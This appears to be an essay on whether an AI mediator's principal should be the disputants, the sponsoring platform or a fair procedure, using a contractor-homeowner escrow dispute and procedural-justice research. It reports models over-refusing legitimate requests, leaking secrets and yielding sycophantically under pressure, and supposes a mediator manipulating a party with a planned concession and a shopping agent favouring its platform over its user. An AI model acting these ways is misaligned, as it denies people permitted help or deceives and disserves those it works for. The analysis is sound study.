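# Fair procedure, rather than either disputant, as the principal of an AI mediator

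## Mediation, principals and the proposal

In mediation, a third party, the mediator, helps the people or organisations in a dispute reach their own agreement but has no power to impose one. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), from the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, is a standard reference in the United States for what mediators owe the parties. Under these standards, a mediator must be impartial, meaning free from favouritism, bias or prejudice, and must withdraw if that becomes impossible. The leading principle is self-determination, which means that each party makes free and informed choices about the process and the outcome, and may leave at any stage.

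An AI mediator is a software system, now usually built on a large language model, that does some or all of a mediator's work. Whoever builds one has to decide whose instructions it will follow. Such systems derive from assistants that take instructions from one user, but a mediation has at least two users, who want different things.

### Who controls the process and who controls the outcome

In negotiation, disputants deal with each other directly or through representatives, without a neutral third party. In arbitration, they agree to accept the decision of a private third party. In court, a judge or jury decides, whether or not both sides wanted to be there. Two terms from the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker help to place mediation among these procedures. Process control is power over what evidence and argument goes into the case, and over who speaks and when.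 Decision control is power over the result. Sevier, in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, describes the pair's article in the California Law Review as a comprehensive theory of how to design legal institutions.

| | Process control | Decision control |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | The parties | The parties, by agreement |
| Mediation | The parties and the mediator share it | The parties, by agreement |
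| Arbitration | The parties present their cases under rules they accepted; the arbitrator runs the hearing | The arbitrator |
| Court judgment | The parties present their cases under rules of law; the judge runs the hearing | The judge or jury |

A party to adjudication gives up the decision but keeps some influence over it. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller, whose work *The New Formalism in Disputing and Dispute Processing* discusses, located the essence of adjudication in how the affected party takes part, by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments to an impartial decision maker. A party to mediation does roughly the opposite, keeping the decision but letting the mediator control much of the process, including when to hold a private session (a confidential conversation with one party, which mediators often call a caucus).

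The distinction between mediation and arbitration still applies when software replaces the human third party. ADR Chambers (2026), a Canadian dispute resolution company, describes its aiADR product as an arbitrator that makes findings of law and fact and reaches a decision, with a human arbitrator checking the reasoning before the company releases the award. An AI mediator makes no award, so it can do well or badly only in the process, through the questions it asks, the information it passes on or withholds, the terms it drafts and when it stops.

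### Principals, agents and loyalty

An agent acts on behalf of a principal, whose instructions it follows and whose interests it serves. The agent owes the principal loyalty, which means taking the principal's side when the principal's interests conflict with the agent's own or an outsider's. A lawyer, for example, is her client's agent. She must be honest with the other side, but she isn't expected to look after its interests.

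AI developers have adopted this vocabulary. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's account of how its Claude models should behave, principals are the people whose instructions the model gives weight to and on whose behalf it acts. The model should consider the interests of other people in a conversation but not take orders from them. In two of the document's examples, the model acts for one side. When it translates, its principal is the person who asked for the translation, not the other person in the conversation. When it negotiates for someone, it should be considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

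Developers usually build assistants on that assumption. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that began to involve people besides their main user. They call the usual design the single-user assumption, meaning that information and authority are organised around one person. One problem is that an assistant may mistake a second person's words for the user's.

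Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, trace the assumption to training. The chat format has one slot for a human speaker, so a developer who wants two people in the conversation usually has to put both people's messages in that slot, labelled by name. Training on human preferences then typically reduces those preferences to a single score. Neither practice teaches a model what to do when two users want incompatible things, and Yang and colleagues suggest that it may favour whoever writes more assertively or appears more often, though they did not measure this directly. In tests of 26 models, they found that performance dropped when users' instructions conflicted and that leaks of private information grew more common as conversations went on. The paper dates from April 2026, so its scores are a poor guide to the newest models, but Chen and colleagues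 still described the single-slot format as standard in September.

Yang and colleagues also express the problem as a formula, which shows how a mediator differs from an office assistant with several bosses. With two users, the system chooses the action that maximizes w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ among the actions that an explicit policy permits. U₁ and U₂ measure how well the action serves each user, and w₁ and w₂ are weights that someone sets from outside. The outside facts were easy to supply in the tests, where a chief executive outranks an engineer, and the human resources director may see the salary database while the engineer may not. Disputants have no such ranking, and if they are fighting over a sum of money, deciding how much weight each one's interests deserve is close to deciding the dispute itself.

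Developers' general rules for conflicting instructions do not fill the gap. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, then those from the user. If two instructions have equal rank, the model should follow the later one. This is sensible when one person changes her mind, but with two opponents in the user's position, the model would follow whoever wrote last. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but none of the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concerns this ordering. A developer can avoid the problem by writing higher-ranking instructions that tell the model how to mediate, but that leaves open what those instructions should say and whom they should serve.

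### The candidates and the proposal

There are four obvious candidates for the mediator's principal. The mediator could treat each party as a separate principal and try to follow both sets of instructions. It could serve the parties jointly, acting only on what they both want. It could serve the sponsor, the court, company or platform that provides and sets up the mediator. Or it could serve the procedure, the rules under which the mediation runs.

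The proposal is the last of these. The mediator follows a stated set of fair rules and obeys a party only as far as those rules allow.

Parties still give plenty of instructions under this arrangement, and the mediator carries out most of them. A party can keep a remark confidential, reject an offer or end the mediation just by asking, if the rules let her, but she cannot see what the other side said in private session unless the rules allow it, however insistently she asks. Similarly, the sponsor may well write the rules, but once a case is under way it cannot give the mediator orders that the rules do not provide for. Because the rules govern only how the mediation runs, the parties keep decision control and may refuse any settlement for any reason or none.

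In terms of Yang and colleagues' formula, the proposal shifts attention from the weights to the policy that defines which actions are permitted, without eliminating the weights. A mediator that only carries messages hardly needs them, but one that suggests a figure does, because raising or lowering the figure favours one side.

Calling a procedure a principal stretches the word, because a set of rules has no interests and sends no messages. The proposal gives the rules the principal's place in the ordering of instructions. Human mediators already work with something similar. Under the *Model Standards*, the parties may help design the process, but a mediator may have to balance their wishes against a duty to conduct a process of good quality. The proposal goes further by ranking the rules above the parties' wishes. For most of a mediation, this looks like serving both parties jointly, but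 the two approaches differ when the parties together ask the mediator to drop a rule.

### AI mediation services in 2026

Companies already sell AI mediation, and their products differ in who makes the first move and who thinks up the terms.

Adri is an AI mediator that Dyspute.ai, a New Hampshire company, completely rebuilt and relaunched in January 2026. According to LawNext's *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri V2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform* (2026), each party has a private intake chat with Adri and corrects a summary of it, and the parties then exchange summaries. Adri makes the first settlement proposal. Renee Jackson, the founder, told LawNext that this avoids arguing over who should make the first offer and gives people something to react to. Each party votes to accept or reject the proposal. The other side sees the vote but not the reasons, which go to Adri in confidence. The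 parties can then respond to further proposals from Adri or make their own offers, which Adri rewords if they are hostile. The process allows up to 15 proposals over seven days. Jackson considers the service best suited to two-party disputes under $25,000. The base price is $299 per mediation.

Dyspute.ai, though, now sells mainly to mediation providers rather than disputants, according to Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri*. Jackson told the magazine that many testers of the first, fully automated version wanted a human somewhere in the process, and that providers invite the parties in and decide case by case whether to intervene. The provider's dashboard shows everything, including the intake chats and the private feedback. A party who confides in Adri is therefore also confiding in whoever runs the case, and she would want to know that beforehand. Some parties will have chosen the service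 before they had a dispute. LawNext reports that 9to5 Docs, which supplies legal agreements to startups, has made Dyspute.ai the default mediator in its dispute clauses, with arbitration elsewhere if mediation fails.

Resolution.inc, which opened to companies in October 2026, starts from the parties' terms instead of a proposal of its own. According to Resolution.inc (2026), each side separately sets out what it would accept, the platform looks for overlap, and any agreement it finds becomes final only when both sides accept it. Either side can call in a human mediator from Levelheaded, the parent company. The parties may be businesses, their customers, or AI agents acting for them, and larger settlements need an extra confirmation by an individual. The company calls the platform neutral. Its announcement gives no prices and does not specify who pays. It reports that 81% of Levelheaded's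 cases that reached a mediation outcome were resolved, but that figure covers Levelheaded's mediation work since 2023, before the platform opened, and excludes cases that never reached an outcome.

Under the *Model Standards*, a mediator may accept unequal payments from the parties if this does not damage impartiality, but should not take a fee that depends on the result or the size of the settlement. A company applying the same test to an AI mediator would have to examine its own revenue as well as the model's behaviour.

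### Ana, Ben and the $10,000

Ben, a homeowner, hired Ana, a contractor, for a renovation through an online marketplace and paid $10,000, which the marketplace holds in escrow. Ana says she has done the job and wants the money released. Ben says part of the work is defective and wants money back. The marketplace supplies an AI mediator, which can talk to each of them privately and draft terms but cannot move the money. If Ana and Ben agree on how to divide the money, the marketplace pays it out. Otherwise, it holds the money until an arbitrator or a court decides.

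Real marketplaces handle such disputes in much the same way, mostly with staff. On fixed-price jobs at the freelance marketplace Upwork, the platform holds the funds and its disputes team makes a nonbinding recommendation. Either side can then ask for binding arbitration by a neutral third party, and the two usually split the fee. If only one side pays while money is in escrow, that side gets the money, and if neither pays, it goes back to the client. A freelancer who cannot afford her share of the fee therefore loses the escrow either way, and she knows this when deciding whether to accept the recommendation. At Bidroom, a marketplace for contractors, the platform's mediator reviews the evidence and proposes a resolution, the contractor may get time to fix the problem, and a final decision on the funds follows by about day 30. A process that ends with such a decision includes decision control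 and is no longer purely mediation.

Suppose Ana says in her private session that she would take $7,000, and Ben says in his that he would let her have $8,000. Any amount in between would suit them both, so a mediator that proposes one is deciding how to divide the $1,000 between those figures. Ben asks how low Ana would go. Ana asks the mediator to tell Ben that she will not go below $9,000, which is untrue. The marketplace wants a settlement by Friday so that it can close the case. If an assistant's usual order of authority applied, the marketplace would come first, as developer, and Ana and Ben would be users of equal rank, each overriding the other in turn.

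A mediator that serves the procedure answers each of these requests by following the procedure's rules. Someone has to specify those rules in enough detail to settle whether Ben gets his answer and where in that $1,000 the proposal falls. Someone also has to explain why the rules bind the mediator even when Ana and Ben both want to drop one. And since the marketplace chose the mediator, configured it and holds the money, it is an open question who could make the marketplace keep to the rules when it would prefer a quick settlement.

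## Why a fair procedure rather than the disputants or the sponsor

It is Friday, Ana and Ben have not settled, and the marketplace wants the case closed today. Ben has sent a dozen long messages about his kitchen and wants the mediator to press Ana to accept $3,000 of the $10,000. Ana has written twice, briefly, to say that she finished the job. The mediator knows from the private sessions that Ana would take $7,000 and that Ben would agree to her getting $8,000. Its next step depends on whether it serves Ana, Ben, the marketplace or a fair procedure.

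### The same Friday under four principals

A procedure can't guide the mediator until someone has written it. Suppose the rules give each party three days to answer an offer, forbid the mediator from urging a figure on anyone, and require it to go through each disputed point with any party who has written little, asking questions about each one.

| Whom the mediator serves | Ben's request to press Ana | Ana's short messages | The marketplace's deadline |
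|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Presses her, using what she said in private | Takes them as a sign that she may give way | Uses it as a threat if that helps Ben |
| Ana and Ben jointly | Has no instruction, because they disagree | Has no instruction, unless both want her to say more | Closes the case only if both agree |
| The marketplace | Presses whoever looks likelier to give way | Sees a chance to finish quickly | Closes the case today |
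| The procedure | Passes on the offer and Ben's reasons, and does not press | Asks her about each alleged defect | Keeps the case open until her three days are up |

A mediator loyal to Ben is his negotiator, and Ana would not have told Ben's negotiator that she would take $7,000. The law professor Joseph Stulberg (2012) explains in *Must a Mediator Be Neutral?* why disputants who choose a mediator together don't end up with one like this. Each would like someone who takes her side and persuades the other, but knows the other would veto such a person, so both settle for someone who at least isn't against them. With software, perhaps nobody makes that choice. If a model favours whoever writes more, as Yang and colleagues suspect, a mediator that the marketplace calls neutral could in effect become Ben's negotiator.

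Loyalty to both parties looks more promising, because both would rather settle between $7,000 and $8,000 than not at all. But it gives the mediator no guidance on which figure to propose, how long to wait for Ana, or whether to question her further.

Yang and colleagues' weights do not give the mediator a satisfactory way to choose a figure between Ana's minimum of $7,000 and Ben's maximum of $8,000. Let x be the amount Ana receives, and suppose that each party cares only about the money. Ana's gain is x − 7,000, and Ben's is 8,000 − x. If each gain has a weight of 0.5, the weighted sum is 500 whatever x is, so every figure in the range is equally good. If Ben's weight is 0.51 and Ana's is 0.49, the best figure is $7,000, and Ben keeps the whole of the disputed $1,000. A rule to propose the midpoint would give $7,500, but a mediator that follows it is already serving a procedure. The rule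 also gives both parties a reason to misstate their private figures once they know about it.

Lawyers who serve two disputants as a neutral face a version of this problem, often when neither disputant has much help from a lawyer of her own. Riskin (1984), in *Toward New Standards for the Neutral Lawyer in Mediation*, wrote that the disputants hope for a more open and humane process, but each risks losing the protection that her own lawyer would normally give. The problem is more severe with a jointly loyal AI mediator, because it acts only on what both parties want and so can do nothing for Ana that Ben opposes.

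The marketplace wants a quick result and may not care who gets the money. The quickest way to settle is usually to press whoever resists least. Today that is probably Ana, who might give in if reminded that arbitration costs money, but on another day it might be Ben. The marketplace could also favor the contractor, because one who pays commission on forty jobs a year is worth more to it than a homeowner who renovates once. A hurried mediator might propose $7,500 and get two quick acceptances, leaving no one with cause to complain, but it would be just as ready to close the case at $3,000 if Ana gave in first.

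The mediator that serves the procedure doesn't need an opinion on whether $3,000 is a fair sum. Ben's dozen messages count for no more than Ana's two, because no rule gives weight to volume. One drawback is that the case stays open over the weekend even if Ana has nothing to add. Another is that where the rules don't cover a question, this mediator is as stuck as the jointly loyal one. Its advantage is that people can write the rules before the dispute, when nobody knows which party will be insistent and which will be quiet.

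### Whom AI developers' models serve

OpenAI already ranks a text above every person. The top level of authority in its *Model Spec*, called root, consists of written rules that no message can override, not even one from OpenAI. A marketplace that builds on OpenAI's model cannot write rules at that level, so it would put its procedure in the developer's instructions, which outrank the users'.

By default, a procedure written this way binds the parties, including Ben, but not the marketplace that sponsors it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets the model up as a maths tutor that gives only hints. A student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, and the model is supposed to keep giving hints. But the preference for the later of two equal instructions applies to developers as well as users, so if the marketplace first supplies the rules and then orders Ana's case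 closed today, the model should close it.

OpenAI wants its model to consider the likely preferences of people outside the chain of command when it interprets an instruction, but those people have no authority over the model, and quoted text carries none of its own. If Ben consults an assistant and quotes Ana's messages, the assistant should consider her preferences but need not follow what she wrote. She gains the same authority as Ben if the marketplace adds her to the conversation as a second user. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shows Off Rapid Shipping Pace With Group Chat Pilot* (2025) reports that OpenAI began testing ChatGPT group chats, in which several people talk to one model, in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. Friends planning a trip in such a chat can accept a rule that favours the last message much more easily than opponents can.

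A sponsor also should not expect the model to look after Ana on its own initiative. OpenAI forbids its models to adopt goals beyond their instructions, and specifically to act as enforcers of law or morality. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, not one for the model to pursue autonomously. Any protection for Ana must therefore be in the instructions.

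Anthropic names three kinds of principal for Claude: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the California Law Review, describes these as a hierarchy in that order. A court or marketplace that uses Claude to mediate therefore ranks below Anthropic and above the disputants. Critics writing in Lawfare object that Anthropic keeps ultimate authority but says little about the consequences for developers and users. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution also describes Claude as helping the people it works "with or on behalf of", whereas a mediator works with both disputants without acting on behalf of either.

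### How well models stay loyal to one side

Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested whether models stay loyal to one principal while talking to someone with opposing interests. In each test, the model gets a briefing from its principal, including private facts and limits. It then talks to another language model that probes, flatters and invents urgency. In one example, the model is selling a used car for $15,000, with a private minimum of $12,000 set by the owner. The model fails if it reveals the minimum, gives in to an ultimatum, hints that the owner is eager to sell, or writes the secret into an advertisement. It also fails if it refuses a reasonable request from the owner, so it cannot do well by refusing everything.

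Li and Shi ran 13 models on 36 tasks under three sets of instructions (108 runs per model) and repeated this five times. Nine models failed in at most 19.5% of runs on average, and one, GLM-4.6, failed in 46%. The other three, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B, failed in 54% to 75%. These three leaked secrets in only 3% of runs but refused legitimate requests in 67%. The nine better models leaked secrets in 12% of runs and wrongly refused requests in 14%. On 24 new tasks, they leaked secrets in 18% of runs.

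The two researchers then tried giving the models seven written rules, beginning with an instruction to treat the other side as a stranger whose credentials and deadlines are negotiating tactics. The rules cut one model's failures from 25% to 12% but did not help the three that refused too much. The researchers also trained smaller models to copy a larger one that had the rules. No method they tried produced a model that reliably both kept secrets and met its principal's reasonable requests, because improving one made the other worse.

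The percentages are weak evidence about current models, which are at least a generation newer. Li also works for Pine AI, a company whose agents handle phone disputes for one side. The kinds of failure matter more here, because a mediator can fail both disputants in each of these ways. It has to keep Ana's $7,000 secret from Ben and Ben's $8,000 secret from Ana, though it is supposed to help them both. The standard remedy of telling the model to treat the other side as a hostile stranger doesn't suit a mediator, which would end up distrusting everyone it talks to. A mediator can use a smaller remedy, which is to label each message with the speaker's role. Under the seven rules, a model mistook its principal for the opponent and refused to help in 9 of 12 trial conversations, and labelling reduced that to 3.

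Li and Shi attribute giving in under pressure to sycophancy, the tendency of models trained on human approval to defer to whoever is speaking, but they do not test this link. If they are right, a mediator is most at risk in private sessions. It may agree with Ben that the defects are serious and then agree with Ana that the job is complete, and neither hears what it told the other. Each comes away more confident and may ask for more. If Ana's minimum rises from $7,000 to $8,500, no figure suits both of them, so a mediator that was loyal to each party in turn has prevented a deal. A procedure can bar the mediator from giving one party a view of the merits that it would not give the other, but whether a model obeys such a rule needs to be tested.

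### Who answers for an unfair deal

Suppose the mediator follows every rule, and on Sunday Ana accepts Ben's $3,000 because she has wages to pay on Monday and can't afford her share of an arbitrator's fee. The defect would cost $1,000 to repair, and an arbitrator would probably have awarded her $9,000. The procedure has produced a bad deal, and everyone except Ana can point to it as an excuse. If she complains later, the marketplace can reply that she had her three days, answered every question and agreed.

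Lawrence Susskind, a professor at MIT, argued in a 1981 article on environmental disputes that mediators should be accountable for more than this. As Stulberg recounts, many readers took him to mean that a mediator has a duty to protect people who are not represented in the talks, such as future generations, and to ensure that the agreement captures all the available joint gains. The environmental mediators Susskind described involved themselves in the substance of the disputes. They worked behind the scenes to find trades and packages, and used the momentum of the talks to pressure holdouts. This view of responsibility is attractive because a mediator who helps shape a deal and can see that it is bad seems to share the blame for it.

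Neither of those duties would protect Ana, however. She is already part of the negotiation, and any split of a fixed sum between two people, including $3,000 for her and $7,000 for Ben, leaves no joint gains unclaimed. Susskind's later account of a good outcome comes closer. He wanted the parties to see it as fair, the process to be efficient, and the result to be stable and wise. A mediator who had to ensure a wise result would have grounds to object to Ana's deal.

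Stulberg answered Susskind in 1981 and restated his position in 2012. His argument depends on distinguishing impartiality from neutrality. An impartial mediator applies the same standard to everyone, while a neutral one has no preferred outcome. He imagines a tenant who withholds two months' rent because the landlord painted her walls white instead of the dark blue she says he agreed to. In most American courts she would lose. A mediator who tells the tenant she must pay and can negotiate only the instalments is impartial, since she would tell any tenant the same, but she has decided the result. The tenant and landlord might otherwise have agreed that the tenant could paint the walls blue and pay to have them repainted before she left, and that the landlord would waive the unpaid rent.

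Stulberg then borrows the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between three kinds of procedural justice. In perfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard for a fair result and a process that always meets it, as when one child cuts the cake and the other chooses. In imperfect procedural justice, there is such a standard but the process sometimes fails to meet it, as in a criminal trial. In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard, and a result is fair because the process was. Stulberg classifies mediation as pure procedural justice. He argues that if mediators must secure wise outcomes, they need a standard of wisdom that the parties did not choose, and mediation becomes a way of steering the parties towards it.

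Stulberg thinks the process must meet six conditions. The parties must be capable of making their own decisions and must have adequate information. Nobody may permanently sign away a fundamental freedom, and the terms must be ones that could in principle be made public. Those whom the outcome affects must be able to take part and raise what matters to them, and people with deeply opposed values must be able to take part without first giving those values up. If the process meets these conditions, he claims, whatever the parties agree on is just. So a mediator should be neutral about the outcome but far from neutral about the process, and she may ask hard questions and suggest ideas as long as she does not push for a result.

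The condition about information helps Ana most. Stulberg himself worries about a tenant who accepts the return of her deposit without knowing that the law entitles her to three times as much. Riskin suggested that the neutral lawyer tell the parties what she thinks their own lawyers would tell them. An AI mediator could likewise explain to both sides what an arbitrator would probably award. That would strengthen Ana's position, but withholding the information would help Ben just as surely. Much of the disagreement between Susskind and Stulberg disappears here, because either could want Ana to know about the $9,000. They still disagree about what should happen if she knows and signs for $3,000 anyway. On the stronger reading of Susskind, the mediator should try to prevent the settlement, whereas Stulberg would leave the choice to her.

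The deal is then hard to accept as just, though Stulberg's conditions imply that it is. None of them covers a party who understands her options but cannot afford the better one. The mediator still has good reason not to block the deal. If it did, Ana would miss her payroll, and the mediator would have taken over decision control based on evidence that no arbitrator had examined. This defence of neutrality is more modest than Stulberg's, but it is enough for the proposal.

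Making a fair procedure the mediator's principal does not entitle anyone to disown the result. Some mediators who push a settlement say in their defense that the parties can always refuse, but Stulberg rejects this because it would excuse almost anything. The sponsor of an AI mediator has even less of an excuse. The mediator can leave each settlement to the parties, but the sponsor is responsible for the pattern across settlements. It runs the same rules in thousands of disputes and can see whether people who write little, or who cannot pay an arbitrator, regularly settle for less than others with similar claims. If they do, the sponsor can change the rules or pay the arbitrator's fee.

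### When the sponsor writes the rules

The marketplace may not want to find such a pattern. It could replace the three days with a single 24-hour window, after which the case goes to arbitration and each side owes half the fee. This rule treats Ana and Ben alike and closes cases quickly, but it puts far more pressure on Ana, who cannot pay, than on Ben. A mediator loyal to this procedure would in effect be loyal to the sponsor, because it would give the marketplace what it wants without being ordered to.

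Agency law gives the objection some support. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) quotes a legal definition that puts the agent under the principal's control. A procedure cannot control anyone, but the marketplace can reconfigure its mediator at any time. The paper also describes how a platform's interests can displace a user's without her noticing. In its example, a shopping agent finds an item at $425 and at $450 and buys the more expensive one because the platform has an arrangement with that seller. A human agent who did this would break the duty of loyalty and could face penalties, but software cannot be penalized.

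Human mediators also face sponsors' rules, but they can refuse to work under them. Stulberg discusses a court programme that allows 45 minutes to mediate the end of a marriage. He also imagines officials who want help with a conflict over wolves on farmland but insist on excluding the farmers and environmental groups, with the federal government paying the whole fee. He thinks mediators may reasonably differ about whether to serve in a flawed process, but he would turn down the wolf case if the arrangement denied the people it affected any meaningful say. A sponsor can look for another mediator, as Stulberg's officials threaten to do, but it has to find one who is willing, whereas it can simply edit an AI mediator's instructions.

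A case shows whether a mediator serves the procedure or the sponsor only when the rules conflict with what the sponsor wants. If the rules give Ana until Monday and the marketplace tells the mediator to close the case on Friday, a mediator that serves the procedure keeps it open. Given the order of authority in OpenAI's *Model Spec*, an ordinary set-up would fail this test, so the builder has to make sure that no such instruction can reach the model once a case has begun. The power to amend the rules matters too, because if the marketplace can rewrite them halfway through a case, or without telling the parties, a mediator that obeys the rules is obeying the marketplace.

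A mediator could pass that test and still be following rules that favoured the sponsor from the start. Detecting this requires judging the rules by a standard the sponsor did not write. One such standard is whether a contractors' association and a consumer group would each have kept a rule if they had been running the service. Stulberg's conditions and research on what disputants regard as fair offer others. The 24-hour window would pass the earlier test as long as the marketplace stuck to it, but it would probably fail Stulberg's condition about information, because a contractor who is on a building site all day has little chance to find out before the deadline what an arbitrator would award her.

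## What research on procedural justice shows about voice, neutrality and respect

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied what makes people regard a procedure as fair. Procedural justice is the fairness of how someone handles a dispute, as distinct from the fairness of the result. Many of their findings concern voice, neutrality and respect. Voice is the chance to state one's case and have it considered. Neutrality means treating the parties by the same standards, without bias. Respect means treating each party with dignity and as someone whose views and rights count.

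The studies nearly always measure how fair a party judges the procedure to be, which may differ from how fair it was. A mediator could listen politely to Ben, ignore everything he said, and still leave him satisfied.

### Control, six criteria and standing in a group

Thibaut and Walker asked American students to imagine various conflicts and several ways of resolving them, including mediation, a decision by a neutral investigator, and a decision by a third party who first heard an advocate for each side. The descriptions left out words such as "lawyer" and "judge" so that students could not pick the system they knew by name. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of the field, reports that a strong majority thought the version with advocates was the fairest. Later studies found the same preference in European countries whose courts rely on an investigating judge. In Asian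 countries, people tended to divide their support between that version and mediation.

Thibaut and Walker explained the preference by self-interest. Someone who has to give up decision control will want to keep process control, because presenting her own evidence improves her chance of a good result. MacCoun concludes that the findings have proved very robust, but that this instrumental explanation of why people value voice has held up less well.

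In his 1980 chapter *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?*, the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six criteria by which people judge whether a procedure is fair.

| Leventhal's criterion | What it asks for | How a mediator could fail Ana or Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same procedure for everyone, and from one occasion to the next | Ben gets three days to answer an offer and Ana gets one |
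| Bias suppression | No self-interest or fixed opinion in whoever runs the procedure | The mediator favours Ana because contractors bring in more commission |
| Accuracy | Good information | The mediator suggests a figure without looking at photographs of the kitchen |
| Correctability | A way to put mistakes right | Ana cannot correct the mediator's summary of what she said |
| Representativeness | Attention to the concerns of everyone affected | The mediator asks only about the defects on Ben's list |
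| Ethicality | Respect for basic moral standards | The mediator passes on Ana's false claim that she will not go below $9,000, knowing that it is false |

Leventhal meant these as criteria people use to judge fairness, but most of them would also help make a procedure fair in fact. Consistency depends most on what people have been led to expect. Kees van den Bos and colleagues found in 1996 that people judge a procedure less fair when it departs from the one they expected. If the marketplace promises private sessions and the mediator skips them, Ana will probably mind more than if nobody had mentioned them. One uncomfortable consequence is that a sponsor can avoid some complaints by promising very little.

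Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, whose 1988 book *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* reshaped the field, gave a different reason why procedures matter to people. Belonging to a group brings rewards that nobody could get alone, but it also means letting other people make decisions that could harm or exclude you. People therefore look for signs of their standing in the group, and the way an authority treats them is one of the best. Lind and Tyler argued that people attend to whether the procedure is neutral, whether they can trust the third party, and signals of their own standing, such as politeness. The first two were already on Leventhal's list, but the third was new, and it explains why a judge's rudeness can leave people unhappy even with a favourable judgment.

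There is good evidence that people care about being treated with respect, although MacCoun observes that hard-headed readers find this almost impossible to believe because politeness seems trivial next to money. Lind and colleagues surveyed people involved in injury lawsuits in three American counties and found that perceived dignity explained more of the variation in satisfaction with the outcome than either the length of the case or its cost to the litigant. Other studies found that fair treatment has a larger effect on people who identify strongly with the group involved, and on people dealing with an authority from their own group. In conflicts between groups, people care more about getting a favourable outcome.

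An AI mediator is not a fellow member of any group, so it is unclear which group, if any, it could speak for. The nearest candidate is the marketplace, and Ana and Ben have different relationships with it. Ana finds work there all year, so she may take a curt message from the mediator as a sign of how the marketplace regards its contractors. Ben is renovating one kitchen and may care mainly about his money. If so, courtesy will do more to help Ana accept a bad result than to help Ben accept one, though nobody has tested this.

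### Speaking after the decision

The instrumental account implies that voice should be worthless once it can no longer change anything. Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested this in 1990 with 179 students, whose task was to complete a number of schedules set by an experimenter.

The researchers randomly assigned the students to three voice conditions. In the first, the experimenter announced a demanding provisional goal, invited the student's opinion, and then set a final goal closer to what the student wanted. In the second, he announced the goal, said that it was final, invited the student's views anyway, listened, and calmly repeated the same goal. In the third, students had no chance to comment. Within each voice condition, students received relevant information about the task, irrelevant information or none, making nine combinations. The final goal was always 10 schedules, so differences in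 workload could not explain differences in how fair the groups rated the procedure.

Students who spoke before the decision gave the highest fairness ratings. But those who spoke after it rated the procedure as fairer than those who never spoke, even though the experimenter had told them that their views would change nothing.

Lind and Tyler's account explains this easily. Being asked for an opinion tells a student that the experimenter thinks her opinion is worth hearing, whether or not he acts on it. But the students who spoke after the decision also reported more control than the silent ones, although speaking gave them none. *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) cites later work by Shapiro and Brett showing that people in this position often believe their comments might still make a difference. Some of the rise in felt fairness may therefore have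 come from students' mistaken belief that they could still influence the decision.

The advantage of speaking early is also hard to interpret. Those students had seen the experimenter drop a tougher goal, and they may have been responding to the concession as well as to being heard. A mediator could exploit this by opening with a figure it never meant to keep. If it first suggests $2,000 for Ana, listens to her objections and then raises the figure to $3,000 as planned, she may well feel that she has been heard.

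Lind and his co-authors saw the danger. They reasoned that voice would increase felt fairness even more when a decision maker hides the fact that comments don't count than it did in their experiment, where the experimenter openly said the decision was final. They thought such concealment was probably more common in real life than openness.

### Evidence from court programmes

In the 1980s, New Jersey introduced arbitration for car accident claims of up to $15,000. Claimants had to attend a short, informal hearing but could reject the arbitrator's award and go to trial. Eligible cases took longer to finish, and many more of them went to a hearing, although officials had expected arbitration to clear the court backlog.

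According to MacCoun, who led the evaluation, the problem was that few of these cases would have gone to trial anyway. Arbitration mostly replaced private settlement, which fell from 92% of cases to 45%. In surveys, litigants on both sides said their main reason for wanting a hearing was to tell their side of the story, which they rated above winning and saving money. Private settlements, usually worked out between lawyers, had never given them that chance.

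Mediation also ends in a settlement, but the parties can tell their stories first, which suggests that it could provide much of what the New Jersey litigants were missing. A mediator that merely collects each side's terms and looks for an overlap would not provide this. The litigants also valued getting a verdict on the merits, which no mediator can offer.

Lind and three colleagues later pooled data from federal courts in nine states, where litigants also went through compulsory arbitration and could refuse the award. Litigants' acceptance of the award was more than twice as strongly associated with their judgments of procedural fairness as with the size of the award, with standardized coefficients of .47 and .20. A standardized coefficient is the number of standard deviations by which one measure changes when another changes by one standard deviation and the rest stay the same.

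This result is more persuasive than most in the field because it concerns what people did with real money at stake, not just what they told an interviewer. It doesn't show that procedure matters twice as much as money. MacCoun warns against such comparisons because the size of a coefficient depends partly on how well the researchers measured each factor and how much it varied in their sample. The dollar value of an award is also a crude measure of how good it is, since $50,000 can be excellent in one case and disastrous in another. And a study of this kind can't fully rule out that litigants who were already inclined to accept looked back on the hearing more kindly.

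Brockner and Wiesenfeld compared 45 studies in 1996 and found that a fair procedure typically had a larger effect when people got a poor outcome. This is encouraging for anyone who must deliver bad news, but it also makes the findings open to abuse, because a soothing procedure works best on the people with the most reason to complain.

Accepting a result is also different from carrying it out. Tyler and Huo surveyed Californians about their dealings with the police and courts. For accepting the outcome, trust in the official's motives had a coefficient of .46, fair treatment .32, and the fairness of the outcome itself .09. For obeying, the coefficients were .12, .06 and .07. Tyler and Huo attribute this to fear of punishment, which can make people obey whatever they think of the procedure. If Ana agrees to take $7,500 from escrow, the marketplace pays it, so compliance is not an issue. If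 she also agrees to redo the tiling, the mediator's courtesy may help persuade her to sign but do little to make her come back and do the work.

### From people who decide to mediators who don't

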